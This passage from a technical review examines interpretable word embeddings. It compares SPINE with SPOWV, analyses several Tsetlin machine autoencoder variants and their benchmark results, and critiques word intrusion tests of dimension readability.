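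Subramanian and colleagues compared settings with an automatic measure of topic coherence, which scores how well the top words of a dimension belong together. This measure tends to agree with human judgement. Settings with high coherence had high reconstruction losses, and their codes did badly on downstream tasks. Subramanian and colleagues therefore set a maximum reconstruction loss, which they don't report, and picked the most coherent codes below it. Faruqui and colleagues had tuned SPOWV on a word-similarity test. This gave SPINE an advantage in the readability comparison, because its settings were chosen for something close to what the word intrusion test measures.

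In the same experiments, adding the partial sparsity loss made the codes 22% more sparse for GloVe and 67% more sparse for word2vec at comparable reconstruction losses. The paper doesn't give the share of zeros in either case, so we can't tell from these gains how many dimensions a reader would have to look at. As a rough guide, if all 1,000 units met the sparsity target exactly with activations of 0 and 1, the average word would have 150 active dimensions, compared with about 270 in SPOWV's codes for GloVe.

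Subramanian and colleagues also replaced both sparsity losses with an L1 penalty. At the same reconstruction loss, the dimensions were less coherent than with the original losses, and weighting the penalty enough to reach similar coherence made reconstruction worse. They suggest two reasons. The L1 penalty pushes every activation towards zero, whereas the partial sparsity loss also pushes strong activations towards 1. The L1 penalty also doesn't depend on how activity is spread over the dimensions. Suppose four words have two-dimensional codes. The L1 penalty is 4 whether all four words have the code (0, 1) or two have (1, 0) and two have (0, 1). With a target of 0.5, the average sparsity loss is 0.25 when all four have the same code, because the second dimension is always on, and zero when they are split evenly.

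This comparison changed both losses at once and gives no figures, so it can't show which explanation matters more. The average sparsity loss also fails to penalize a unit that is zero for every word.

### Results on tasks

Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original dense vectors and with SPOWV on seven tasks, most of which were also used to evaluate SPOWV. The classifier received the average of the word vectors for sentences and news posts, and the three vectors placed end to end for three-word noun phrases. For the word-similarity test, which covers 294 pairs and needs no classifier, the table shows the rank correlation with people's ratings, multiplied by 100. The other figures are percentages of correct answers. The last row is calculated from the rows above it, excluding word similarity.

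| Task | GloVe | SPOWV from GloVe | SPINE from GloVe | word2vec | SPOWV from word2vec | SPINE from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
| Question type | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sports news | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
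| Noun phrases | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |
| Average of the six classification tasks | 78.96 | 81.08 | 82.10 | 81.45 | 83.31 | 81.90 |

SPINE vectors built from GloVe did better than the original dense vectors on every task except word similarity. Those built from word2vec did better than the originals on only three of the seven tasks, and their average gain on the classification tasks was less than half a point. SPINE beat SPOWV on four of the seven tasks when both started from GloVe, and on two when both started from word2vec. The paper's conclusion that SPINE outperforms the original vectors therefore holds for GloVe but hardly for word2vec.

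Many of the differences are also small. For instance, the one-point gap between SPOWV and SPINE on question types amounts to 5 of the 500 test questions, and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor significance tests. SPOWV's lead on computer news with word2vec is much larger, at about 55 of 777 posts. SPOWV may also have been at a disadvantage, because its codes had 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE, whereas Faruqui and colleagues got their best results for GloVe with 3,000.

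SPINE's clearest weakness is word similarity, where the score fell from 66.82 to 64.77 with GloVe and from 68.42 to 62.79 with word2vec. A possible reason, based on the miniature network, is that activations close to 0 or 1 record which groups a word belongs to but lose much of the finer detail needed to rank word pairs by similarity. A classifier that only separates baseball from hockey can work without that detail.

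Two later studies found the same weakness. Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on medical articles and used SPINE and SPOWV to turn them into codes of 1,000 dimensions. On five similarity and relatedness tests, SPINE's codes from skip-gram scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower than the dense vectors, while SPOWV's scored within 0.02 of them or higher. On classification tasks using posts from patients' forums, SPINE's average accuracy was about the same as that of the dense vectors (70.7% against 70.5% with GloVe, 70.4% against 70.8% with skip-gram), and SPOWV did slightly better than SPINE in all six comparisons.

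Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, trained SPINE ten times on each of two smaller text collections. SPINE's average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.02 to 0.12 lower than word2vec's in all six comparisons, even though they kept the best results SPINE reached during training. Training on the larger collection, of 40 million words, took about 10 hours for SPINE and about 8 minutes for word2vec on the same four processor cores. Prouteau and colleagues note that a quarter of SPINE's training might have been enough.

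Prouteau and colleagues also checked whether a word keeps the same nearest neighbours when the whole procedure is repeated. Between two runs of word2vec, 38% to 50% of the neighbours changed. With SPINE, the share was mostly above 80%, so two runs would typically agree on at most two of a word's ten nearest neighbours. Some of this instability comes from the word2vec vectors that SPINE starts from, but SPINE evidently adds to it. Conclusions drawn from the neighbours in one run may therefore not hold in another. They were comparing SPINE with their own method, which was far more stable. Their text collections were also tiny compared with the original ones, and larger collections might give steadier results.

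### The number of hidden units

SPINE uses 1,000 units as a compromise between interpretability and performance on downstream tasks. The dimensions were less coherent and harder to interpret with 500 units. They became more coherent and easier to interpret with 2,000 or more, but downstream performance dropped severely. Subramanian and colleagues give no figures for either change.

They explain the trade-off with its extreme case, an embedding that has a separate dimension for every word. With more dimensions, each one can specialise in a smaller group of words, which makes the group easier to name but means fewer words share a dimension.

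But this can't be a general rule for sparse codes. SPOWV's average score on its tasks kept rising until the codes were ten times as long as the dense vectors, while SPINE's performance on its tasks already suffered when the codes were less than seven times as long. The two methods differ in their losses, their range of values and how their settings were chosen, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

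### Whether a neural model is more expressive

Subramanian and colleagues credit SPINE's success to the expressiveness of neural networks, which can apply non-linear transformations, and contrast this with linear matrix factorisation, the category in which they place SPOWV. The decoder gives no support to this explanation. Written out, it computes

$$\tilde{x} = b_o + \sum_h z_h d_h$$

where $d_h$ is the column of $W_o$ that belongs to unit $h$. This is a weighted sum of basis vectors, just as in SPOWV, plus a constant. Since the weights must lie between 0 and 1, SPINE's decoder can't produce any vector that SPOWV couldn't produce with the same basis vectors and one more for the constant.

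SPINE's encoder and SPOWV's step from the dense vector to the code are both non-linear. In the worked example for SPOWV, shrinking the vector for "dog" to a tenth of its length made its code all zeros, whereas a linear function would have given a tenth of the original code.

SPINE's encoder is the more limited of the two, because each unit computes its activation independently of the others. In the same example, the basis vector $d_2 = (0, 1)$ had a coefficient of 3.5 for "car", at (−3, 4), but 0 for "dog", at (3, 4), because another basis vector already accounted for most of "dog". A unit that measured only how far a word extends in the direction of $d_2$ would get 4 for both words, and adding a constant could not make it active for one and inactive for the other. Training can find different weights that separate these two words, but each unit must still use a single weighted sum for every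 word.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They consider vectors that mix a few active components out of many and have fewer dimensions than there are components, under conditions that make it possible to recover the components. An encoder like SPINE's, with one linear step followed by a non-linear function, can't recover them for every input. The linear step computes more sums than the vector has numbers (1,000 from 300 in SPINE), so the sums can't all vary independently.

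In an experiment with 8-dimensional vectors and 16 components, 3 of them active at a time, sparse coding recovered the true codes more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder, measured by the correlation between true and recovered codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also treats a sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding that can miss better codes.

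The approximation works best when the basis vectors are nearly perpendicular. Makhzani and Frey prove this for their own network, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. Let $k$ be the number of active dimensions, $\mu$ the largest cosine (ignoring signs) between any two basis vectors, and $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\min}$ the largest and smallest of the active values. A single pass is certain to find the right active dimensions if

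$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2\,z_{\max}}$$

With 1,000 basis vectors in 300 dimensions, $\mu$ can't be lower than about 0.048, so even if all the active values are equal, the guarantee covers at most ten active dimensions. A single pass may still succeed with more, but this isn't guaranteed. In return, SPINE can encode a new word with one matrix multiplication, while SPOWV has to run an optimisation.

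If SPINE's dimensions are more readable than SPOWV's, as its intrusion scores indicate, something else must explain the difference. The test with the L1 penalty suggests that SPINE's losses are the reason, because the penalty lowered coherence at a given reconstruction loss without making the encoder less expressive. Tuning for coherence may have helped, but it is probably not the whole reason. Samadi and colleagues chose the settings of both methods by how similar the top words of a dimension were, and SPINE still scored higher on how well dimensions match medical categories. SPINE scored 18.1 and SPOWV 9.9 on GloVe vectors, and 16.7 and 12.3 on skip-gram vectors. However, their SPOWV codes included negative values, so SPINE's restriction to positive ones is another possible cause.

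A more accurate encoder doesn't necessarily make the dimensions easier to read either. When O'Neill and colleagues applied sparse coding and a sparse autoencoder to vectors from the language model GPT-2, the resulting dimensions scored about equally on an automatic test of readability, although they say they hadn't optimised their sparse coding for a problem of that size.

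## Words as logical clauses: the Tsetlin machine autoencoder

The Tsetlin machine autoencoder (TM-AE) starts from text and works only with words, logical ANDs and whole numbers, whereas SPOWV and SPINE start from unreadable dense vectors. Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues (2024) present it in *Tsetlin Machine Embedding* as the first word embedding based on logic. Each dimension is a clause, such as "went AND hospital", and is active for the words the clause helps predict.

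The underlying Tsetlin machine is a classifier that learns clauses from labelled examples. Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced it in 2018, and researchers have since applied it to tasks such as sentiment analysis and fake news detection. TM-AE needs no labels because it learns to predict each word in a text from the other words.

### Clauses, weights and masking

TM-AE treats a text as a set of words. "The actor was brilliant" becomes the set of "actor", "brilliant", "the" and "was", without order or repetition. Let $x_k$ be 1 if word $k$ occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. A clause $C_j$ is an AND over some subset $L_j$ of the vocabulary:

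$$C_j(x) = \bigwedge_{k \in L_j} x_k$$

All words share one pool of clauses. An integer weight $w_{kj}$ connects clause $j$ to word $k$, and it is positive if the clause counts as evidence for the word and negative if it counts against it. To predict whether word $k$ occurs in a text, the method first sets $x_k$ to 1 whatever the text contains, so that the clauses have no access to the answer. This step is called masking. The method then adds up the weights of the clauses that are true and predicts that the word is present if the sum is zero or more:

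$$\hat{x}_k = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_j w_{kj}\, C_j(x \text{ with } x_k = 1) \ge 0$$

Bhattarai and colleagues illustrate this with three words and two clauses.

| Clause | Weight for "brilliant" | Weight for "actor" | Weight for "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant AND actor | +4 | +1 | −7 |
| actor AND awful | −5 | +2 | +6 |

Suppose the text is "brilliant actor" and the word to predict is "brilliant". The first clause is true, and the second is false because "awful" is missing. The sum is +4, so the method correctly predicts that "brilliant" is present. If the text is "awful actor", masking sets "brilliant" to 1, and both clauses are true. The sum is 4 − 5 = −1, so the method correctly predicts that "brilliant" is absent.

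The first clause, "brilliant AND actor", is true of "awful actor" only because the method masks the word it is predicting. When that word is "brilliant", the clause reduces to "actor", which fits both texts. Without the weight of −5 on the other clause, the method would predict "brilliant" every time.

### How a clause learns its words

Each clause has a graded memory, which stores a position for every word in the vocabulary. The paper's illustration uses four positions. Words in positions 1 and 2 are "forgotten", and words in positions 3 and 4 are "memorised" and belong to the clause. The small counter that holds a word's position is a Tsetlin automaton, which gives the machine its name.

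For each training example, the method computes the weighted sum $v$ for the target word and compares it with a margin $T$. The aim is a sum of $T$ when the word is present and $-T$ when it is absent. Any sum outside this range counts as the nearest limit. Each clause then has the following chance of an update:

$$\frac{T - v}{2T} \ \text{ if the word is present}, \qquad \frac{T + v}{2T} \ \text{ if it is absent}$$

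With the paper's margin of 1,200, each clause has a 50% chance of being updated when the sum is 0. If the word is present, the chance falls to 25% at a sum of 600 and to zero at 1,200.

The table shows the three kinds of update, or feedback, for a clause whose weight for the target word is zero or positive.

| Feedback | Target word in the text? | Clause true? | Change in the clause's memory | Change in the weight |
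|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Yes | Yes | Words in the text move up one position, and each absent word moves down with probability $1/s$ | +1 |
| Erase | Yes | No | Each word moves down with probability $1/s$ | None |
| Reject | No | Yes | Forgotten words that are absent from the text move up one position | −1 |

The setting $s$, called specificity, controls how easily words drop out of a clause. The target word keeps its position throughout.

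In an invented example, a clause has "actor" in position 3 and "awful" in position 2, so it contains only "actor". The target word is "brilliant" and $s$ is 5. The first text is "brilliant actor", which triggers recognise feedback. "Actor" rises to position 4, and "awful" has a one-in-five chance of dropping to position 1. If "awful" stays at 2 and the next text contains "actor" but neither "brilliant" nor "awful", the clause is true even though the target word is absent. Reject feedback then lifts "awful" to position 3, and the clause becomes "actor AND awful", which is false for this text. If "brilliant actor" comes up again, the clause is false for that text too, and erase feedback gives "awful" a one-in-five chance of dropping out.

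Clauses with negative weights learn to recognise texts without the target word. They follow the same rules, with presence and absence swapped and the weight changes reversed. So when any clause is true during an update, its weight goes up by 1 if the word is present and down by 1 if it is absent. The clause's final weight is its starting value plus the number of updates in which it was true with the word present, minus the number in which it was true with the word absent.

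A difference between counts is easier to follow than a number learned by gradient descent. But the words in the clause can change many times while the counts accumulate, and many of these changes depend on chance. A person can easily check a finished clause against a text, but to find out why it contains a particular word, they would have to rerun the training with the same random numbers.

### Examples made from 25 texts

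TM-AE trains on merged texts rather than single ones. For each word in each round, it chooses at random whether to build an example with the word or without it. It then picks 25 texts that all contain the word, or 25 that all lack it, and merges them into one set of words. Bhattarai and colleagues merge texts so that rare context words turn up more often. For instance, a word that occurs in 1% of texts occurs in about 22% of merged sets.

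Merging also changes what an AND means. Two unrelated words that each occur in 1% of texts would occur together in only 0.01% of texts, but in about 5% of merged sets of 25. One of the clauses linked to "heart" is "woman AND love", which means that both words tend to occur somewhere among 25 texts that mention a heart, not necessarily in the same text.

### Reading the embedding off the weights

After training, a word's embedding is its list of weights with the negative ones set to zero. In the three-word example, "brilliant" gets (4, 0), "actor" gets (1, 2) and "awful" gets (0, 6). "Actor" has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with "brilliant" and 0.89 with "awful", while "brilliant" and "awful" have a similarity of 0. The purely logical version replaces each positive weight with 1, so the three words become (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

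The main experiments used 600 clauses, and each word was linked to at most 10% of them. A word therefore has at most 60 active dimensions, far fewer than in SPOWV's codes for GloVe. Each dimension is defined in words, so a reader doesn't have to guess a label from a list of top words.

Bhattarai and colleagues show an excerpt with nine target words and 11 clauses. "Surgery" and "heart" share the clauses "went AND hospital" and "old AND disease AND patient". Only "surgery" is linked to "injury AND game AND racing". The paper cites the clauses that two words don't share as evidence that the embedding captures distinct meanings, but the method never assigns an occurrence of "heart" to a particular meaning.

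The excerpt probably makes the clauses look easier to read than they usually are. It shows the clauses that were true most often, and these tend to be short, because adding a word to an AND can't make it true more often. Bhattarai and colleagues don't report the average clause length and didn't test whether people can understand the clauses.

### Similarity scores

Bhattarai and colleagues trained TM-AE and dense embeddings on the One Billion Word collection to compare them. FastText is similar to word2vec but also uses parts of words. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and people's ratings.

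| Test | word2vec | FastText | GloVe | TM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| MEN | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| MTurk-287 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| RG-65 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

TM-AE has the lowest average, but it is close to FastText. Its worst result is on SimLex, where its score is little more than half of word2vec's. SimLex measures similarity rather than association, so "coffee" and "cup" should get a low score. Clauses learned from merged texts probably capture association better than similarity, since words like "coffee" and "cup" occur in the same sets.

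Bhattarai and colleagues also compute the cosine between the list of human ratings and the list of model similarities, treating each list as a vector. TM-AE averages 0.89 on this measure and word2vec averages 0.85. The rank correlations are a better guide, because the cosine is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. If the ratings ran evenly from 0 to 10, an embedding that gave every pair of words the same similarity would score 0.87.

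On a test of sorting words into categories, TM-AE scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.54 for both GloVe and FastText and 0.59 for word2vec.

### The claim to beat GloVe

According to the paper's abstract, the logical embedding outperforms GloVe on six classification tasks. The tasks are to sort news articles by topic (R8 and R52), questions by type (TREC), sentences as subjective or objective (SUBJ), and film reviews by sentiment (SST-2 and SST-5). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the averages are calculated from the rows above them.

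| Task | GloVe | TM-AE, purely logical | TM-AE with GloVe vectors for missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | 96.31 | 96.10 | 97.80 |
| R52 | 90.34 | 91.23 | 94.23 |
| TREC | 95.20 | 96.40 | 96.80 |
| SUBJ | 86.20 | 85.80 | 86.70 |
| SST-2 | 76.38 | 75.61 | 79.30 |
| SST-5 | 47.47 | 47.80 | 49.75 |
| Average | 81.98 | 82.16 | 84.10 |

The purely logical version beats GloVe on only three of the six tasks. The version that beats GloVe on all six takes about 20% of its vocabulary from GloVe. Even this version has a lower F1 score than GloVe on SST-5 (0.44 to 0.46), with each category weighted equally.

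The purely logical version was at a disadvantage because One Billion Word lacked about 20% of the words in the tasks, and Bhattarai and colleagues gave those words random vectors. The GloVe vectors came from a collection about five times as large. Equal accuracy is therefore a good result for TM-AE. A fairer comparison would have given GloVe random vectors for the same words, or trained both methods on the same texts. The paper reports no repeated runs, although several of the differences are below one percentage point.

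The classifier in these tests was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. Its weights can't be read as an explanation of its decisions, unlike those of a linear classifier on the same embedding. The experiment shows that clauses retain useful information about words, but the whole system is opaque. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with transformers such as BERT.

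### Training one word at a time

TM-AE has to learn all the words together because they share the same clauses. Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Multi-phase Word Embedding Using Conjunctive Propositional Clauses* that training on 100 target words took about 9 hours and 35 minutes. Adding, removing or replacing a single word meant retraining from the start.

The two-phase method gives each word its own clauses. The first phase trains on one target word at a time and allows negated words, so a clause can require that a word be absent. For "car", it produced 1,600 clauses, including "driver AND road". Users can add a word by training it separately and keeping everything else.

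Clauses from separate runs have no common basis for comparison, however, so a second phase relates the words to one another. It samples a target word's clauses, looks up the clauses of every word in them, samples those clauses in turn, and collects their words. The resulting set replaces the merged texts as the training input. As an example, Kadhim and colleagues suggest that "drive" might get the clause "vehicle AND (license OR smooth)", in which "license" comes from the clauses for "drive" and "smooth" from those for "road". A single clause in a Tsetlin machine can't contain an OR, so this would have to be a summary of two clauses. To trace it, a reader would have to follow two rounds of training and several random samples.

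The two-phase method did worse than TM-AE. Its average rank correlation over four similarity tests was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for TM-AE and 0.52 for word2vec. Its average cosine between human ratings and model similarities was higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.87 for both of the others. On MTurk-287, however, its cosine was 0.97 while its rank correlation was only 0.40, which confirms that the cosine is not very informative.

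The vocabulary has 40,000 words with 1,600 clauses each, or 64 million clauses in total. Training it took six months on an Nvidia DGX H100 server.

### Omni TM-AE: from clauses to memory positions

The next version, *Omni TM-AE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), needs only one phase. It still trains each word separately but takes the embedding from the memory positions, or states, of all words in the vocabulary, including those outside the clauses.

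Each clause stores a state for every word $x_i$ and another for its negation $\neg x_i$. The states run from 0 to 255, and only those above a threshold of about 128 put the word or its negation in the clause. Let $C^+$ be the clauses with positive weights for the target word, $t$ their number, and $n_c(\cdot)$ a state in clause $c$. Dimension $i$ of the embedding is then

$$e_i = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{t} \sum_{c \in C^+} \big( n_c(x_i) - n_c(\neg x_i) \big) \right\rfloor$$

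where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose a target word has two positive clauses. In these, "vehicle" has the states 20 and 10, and "not vehicle" has 90 and 121. The differences are −70 and −111, their average is −90.5, and the value on the "vehicle" dimension is −91.

The embedding has one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, so every vector contains 40,000 integers. The table compares its rank correlations with those of 100-dimensional dense embeddings trained on the same texts. The last row is calculated from the four tests other than RG-65.

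| Test | word2vec | FastText | GloVe | Omni TM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.587 | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| MTurk-287 | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.513 | 0.525 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.470 | 0.488 | 0.460 | 0.479 |
| MEN | 0.562 | 0.580 | 0.559 | 0.597 |
| RG-65 | 0.544 | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.644 |
| Average | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.512 | 0.546 |
| Average without RG-65 | 0.545 | 0.562 | 0.509 | 0.522 |

Omni TM-AE matches word2vec on average only because of its score on RG-65, which has 65 word pairs but counts as much as MEN, which has 3,000. Scores on such a small test also vary widely between experiments. The original TM-AE scored 0.75 on RG-65 in its own paper, 0.63 in the multi-phase paper and 0.51 in the Omni paper. Kadhim and colleagues left out SimLex, the test on which TM-AE had done worst.

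Another test grouped documents from five collections into clusters and compared the clusters with the documents' labels. Omni TM-AE averaged 0.370 on normalised mutual information, and word2vec averaged 0.388. Omni TM-AE had the highest average on the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect ones, scoring 0.157 against word2vec's 0.154. This lead comes entirely from the AG News collection, and word2vec's average over the other four is slightly higher.

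### What remains of the logic

In TM-AE, a reader could interpret a dimension by reading its clause, but in Omni TM-AE the clauses no longer serve as dimensions. Kadhim and colleagues illustrate the reason with a clause for "happy" from a run with a small vocabulary. The clause contains only the word "fox", while words such as "sad", "angry" and "rich" have lower states and are left out. This clause is readable but useless as a description of happiness. Omni TM-AE uses the states of the excluded words because they are more informative.

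The Tsetlin machine autoencoder's output resembles the tables of the Hyperspace Analogue to Language more than it resembles a set of rules. Each value is a learned score for how the presence or absence of a vocabulary word is associated with the target. The score is calculated from an average, without a logical AND. Training still uses logic, because whether a clause is true determines which states change.

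The vectors are also unlikely to be sparse. A dimension is zero only if the two states are almost equal on average, so nearly all of the 40,000 values may be non-zero. Kadhim and colleagues don't report the share of zeros. A reader could sort the dimensions by value and look at the largest, as with a table of counts, but couldn't read the whole vector.

Absent words have a large influence on the values. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, most words have states between 0 and 25, while their negations spread over much higher states. *Exploring State Space and Reasoning by Elimination in Tsetlin Machines* (2024) had already studied the states to make clauses more descriptive. "Reasoning by elimination" means that a clause characterises a word partly by the words that don't occur near it. This may help distinguish words, but it conflicts with the case for non-negative embeddings, since people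 rarely describe things by what they lack.

Kadhim and colleagues argue that the method remains transparent because its steps, such as rewards, penalties and comparisons with a threshold, are simple. Each step is simple, but with 32 clauses and 80,000 words and negations, training a single target word involves about 2.6 million states, all of which change partly at random.

One example from Kadhim and colleagues suggests that the states don't readily explain the result. In a plot of the embedding, "partner" appeared close to "engineer". To find out why, they counted how many of the training texts contained "partner" together with certain other words. It occurred with "network" in 552 documents and with "software" in 355, but with "engineer" in only 29. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the training texts, and anyone could look for a similar one for word2vec.

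### The comparison with BERT

Kadhim and colleagues compare Omni TM-AE with BERT by using their embeddings to replace words in IMDB film reviews, then having other programs classify the altered reviews. They report an average accuracy of 83.0% with Omni TM-AE and 81.1% with BERT.

The procedure replaces 5% of the words in each review, choosing the replacements according to the review's correct label. In a positive review, it replaces a word with one of its five nearest neighbours in the embedding. In a negative review, it uses one of the five least similar words among the original word's 400 nearest neighbours. Six classifiers, including logistic regression and a Tsetlin machine, then sort the altered reviews into positive and negative, and the score is their average accuracy.

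This design makes the scores hard to interpret. Positive reviews get close substitutes and negative ones get distant substitutes, so the replacements carry information about the label. A classifier could use that information if the procedure also altered the test reviews. If it altered only the training reviews, the score mainly measures how much harm the replacements did. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test reviews were altered, and it gives no accuracy for unaltered reviews.

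BERT can classify a review directly, but in this test it only proposes substitutes. Word2vec scored 83.5%, more than both BERT and Omni TM-AE, so it is doubtful that the test measures how well an embedding captures the meaning of a review.

GloVe's average over the six classifiers also rose from 70.7% in the multi-phase paper, which used the same kind of test, to 81.3% in the Omni paper. BERT averaged about 81% in both, ahead of the multi-phase method's 79.5%. Omni TM-AE's two-point lead therefore means little, since an unchanged method's score can shift by ten points between papers.

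### Faster training and borrowed meaning

Omni TM-AE cut training from months to days, mainly because it uses 32 clauses per word instead of 1,600 and goes through its examples 4 times instead of 25. *FastOmniTMAE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) made training faster still. Earlier versions have to evaluate every clause and add up the weights before updating any clause. FastOmniTMAE drops this sum, so the clauses can be updated independently and in parallel.

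In a test with 100 target words, training took 310 seconds instead of 1,709. The average rank correlation across the five similarity tests and five runs was 0.537, compared with 0.543 for Omni TM-AE, 0.542 for word2vec and 0.550 for FastText. Kadhim and colleagues conclude that the weights, which had been the embedding in TM-AE, mainly served to slow the updates as training progressed.

Graphics processors, which speed up most neural networks, don't help here because their design favours arithmetic with decimal numbers over logical operations. On the same server, training 44 words took 87 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor and 493 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. At this rate, one core of the ordinary processor would take about 22 hours to train a vocabulary of 40,000 words, not counting the time to prepare the examples.

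The 2026 paper also tested the clauses in their original role, predicting whether a text goes with a target word. FastOmniTMAE had F1 scores above 0.6 (1 is perfect), while Omni TM-AE fell to 0.56 as training continued. The clauses predict words only moderately well, although the embeddings built from the same states are competitive with word2vec.

Two other studies from 2026 keep the clauses short and readable and take knowledge of meaning from a language model, but they classify texts and don't produce word embeddings. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive due to plot", and had it write example texts for each reason. A Tsetlin machine without negated words then learned clauses from these examples. For "positive due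 to plot", the words with the highest states included "story", "engaging", "intriguing" and "twist". A second Tsetlin machine received such words as additional inputs when it classified real texts.

*Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses BERT embeddings to find additional words. It sorts news articles into 200 clusters by their embeddings, and a Tsetlin machine learns which words are typical of each cluster. The final classifier then receives the words in a text together with the typical words of its cluster. On AG News, this method reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for an ordinary Tsetlin machine, 90.1% for an earlier approach that added similar words from GloVe, and 95.7% for the larger version of BERT used as a classifier.

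Both methods leave out negated words while learning these word lists to make the clauses easier to read, whereas Omni TM-AE relies heavily on negation. The two methods differ in how far a person can follow a decision about a new text. The method with GPT-4o examples uses the language model only before training ends, and clauses alone assign the extra words to a new text. With the clusters, BERT or a similar model chooses a cluster for each text. A reader can see that the classifier used "basketball" and "olympic" as typical words of the text's cluster, but the choice of cluster depends on a dense embedding.

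## Testing whether people can read the dimensions

Most studies of readable embeddings measure readability with the word intrusion test, in which people try to spot a word that doesn't belong with the others. Chang and colleagues devised the test in 2009 for topic models, which group the words of a text collection into themes, and Murphy and colleagues later applied it to word embeddings. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that the intruding word is easier to notice when the top words of a topic belong to a recognisable category.

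### How the test works

To build a test item, the experimenter sorts the vocabulary by its values on one dimension and takes the top four words. The fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of the list but must be in the top 10% on some other dimension. This makes it less likely that the intruder stands out just because it is an odd word. A judge sees the five words in random order and tries to pick the intruder. Random guesses will be right 20% of the time.

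One SPINE dimension has the top words "villages", "hamlet", "villagers" and "village". If the intruder were "keyboard", a top word on another SPINE dimension, almost anyone would find it. Faruqui and colleagues give a harder sample item, made up of "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity". A judge can pair "naval" with "marine" and "industrial" with "technological", which leaves "identity" as the intruder, but may still be unable to say what the dimension stands for.

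The test therefore sets a lower standard than naming a dimension. Paulo and Belrose (2025) defend this standard in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They call a dimension interpretable if a person can intuitively tell the examples that activate it from those that don't, even when its meaning doesn't fit into a short description. However, explaining a classifier's decision to others requires a description.

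### Why SPOWV scored 71% in one study and 28% in another

Faruqui and colleagues compared SPOWV's sparse codes with the dense vectors they came from. They took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of their four sets of vectors, which gave 100 items for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse codes. Three judges answered every item, averaging 57% accuracy on the dense vectors and 71% on the sparse codes.

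The paper's text calls these two figures agreement between judges, but its table lists them as accuracy and shows agreement rising from 70% to 77%. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. The kappa values of 0.40 and 0.45 are about what one would get by counting whether two judges were both right or both wrong. If kappa was calculated that way, two judges who picked different wrong words counted as agreeing.

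Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random for each version of SPINE and SPOWV, and tested the original 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors in the same way. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used. When all three disagreed, the researchers chose one of their answers at random. The last row of the table shows how three people guessing independently would score.

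| Vectors | Correct | At least two workers agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% | 76% | 22% |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 28.18% | 74% | 21% |
| SPINE from GloVe | 68.35% | 83% | 47% |
| word2vec | 26.08% | 77% | 18% |
| SPOWV from word2vec | 41.75% | 79% | 28% |
| SPINE from word2vec | 74.83% | 91% | 48% |
| Guessing | 20% | 52% | 4% |

Chance could explain SPOWV's lead of about 5 points over the dense GloVe vectors on 300 questions, but SPINE's lead over SPOWV is far too large for that.

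Judges can agree without having understood a dimension. With GloVe, all three workers agreed on 22% of questions, over five times the rate expected from guessing, yet they were hardly more accurate than chance, so they must often have agreed on a wrong word. Musil and Mareček (2022) observed this directly with word2vec dimensions in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. All three annotators picked the intruder in 9% of items and the same wrong word in 12%.

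SPOWV's score fell from 71% in the first study to 28% and 42% in the second. The score for dense vectors also fell, from 57% to 23% and 26%, so the way Subramanian and colleagues produced the SPOWV codes is unlikely to be the only cause. The same pool of workers did well on SPINE, so carelessness isn't a good explanation either. Majority voting usually raises accuracy, so it probably made the gap between the studies smaller.

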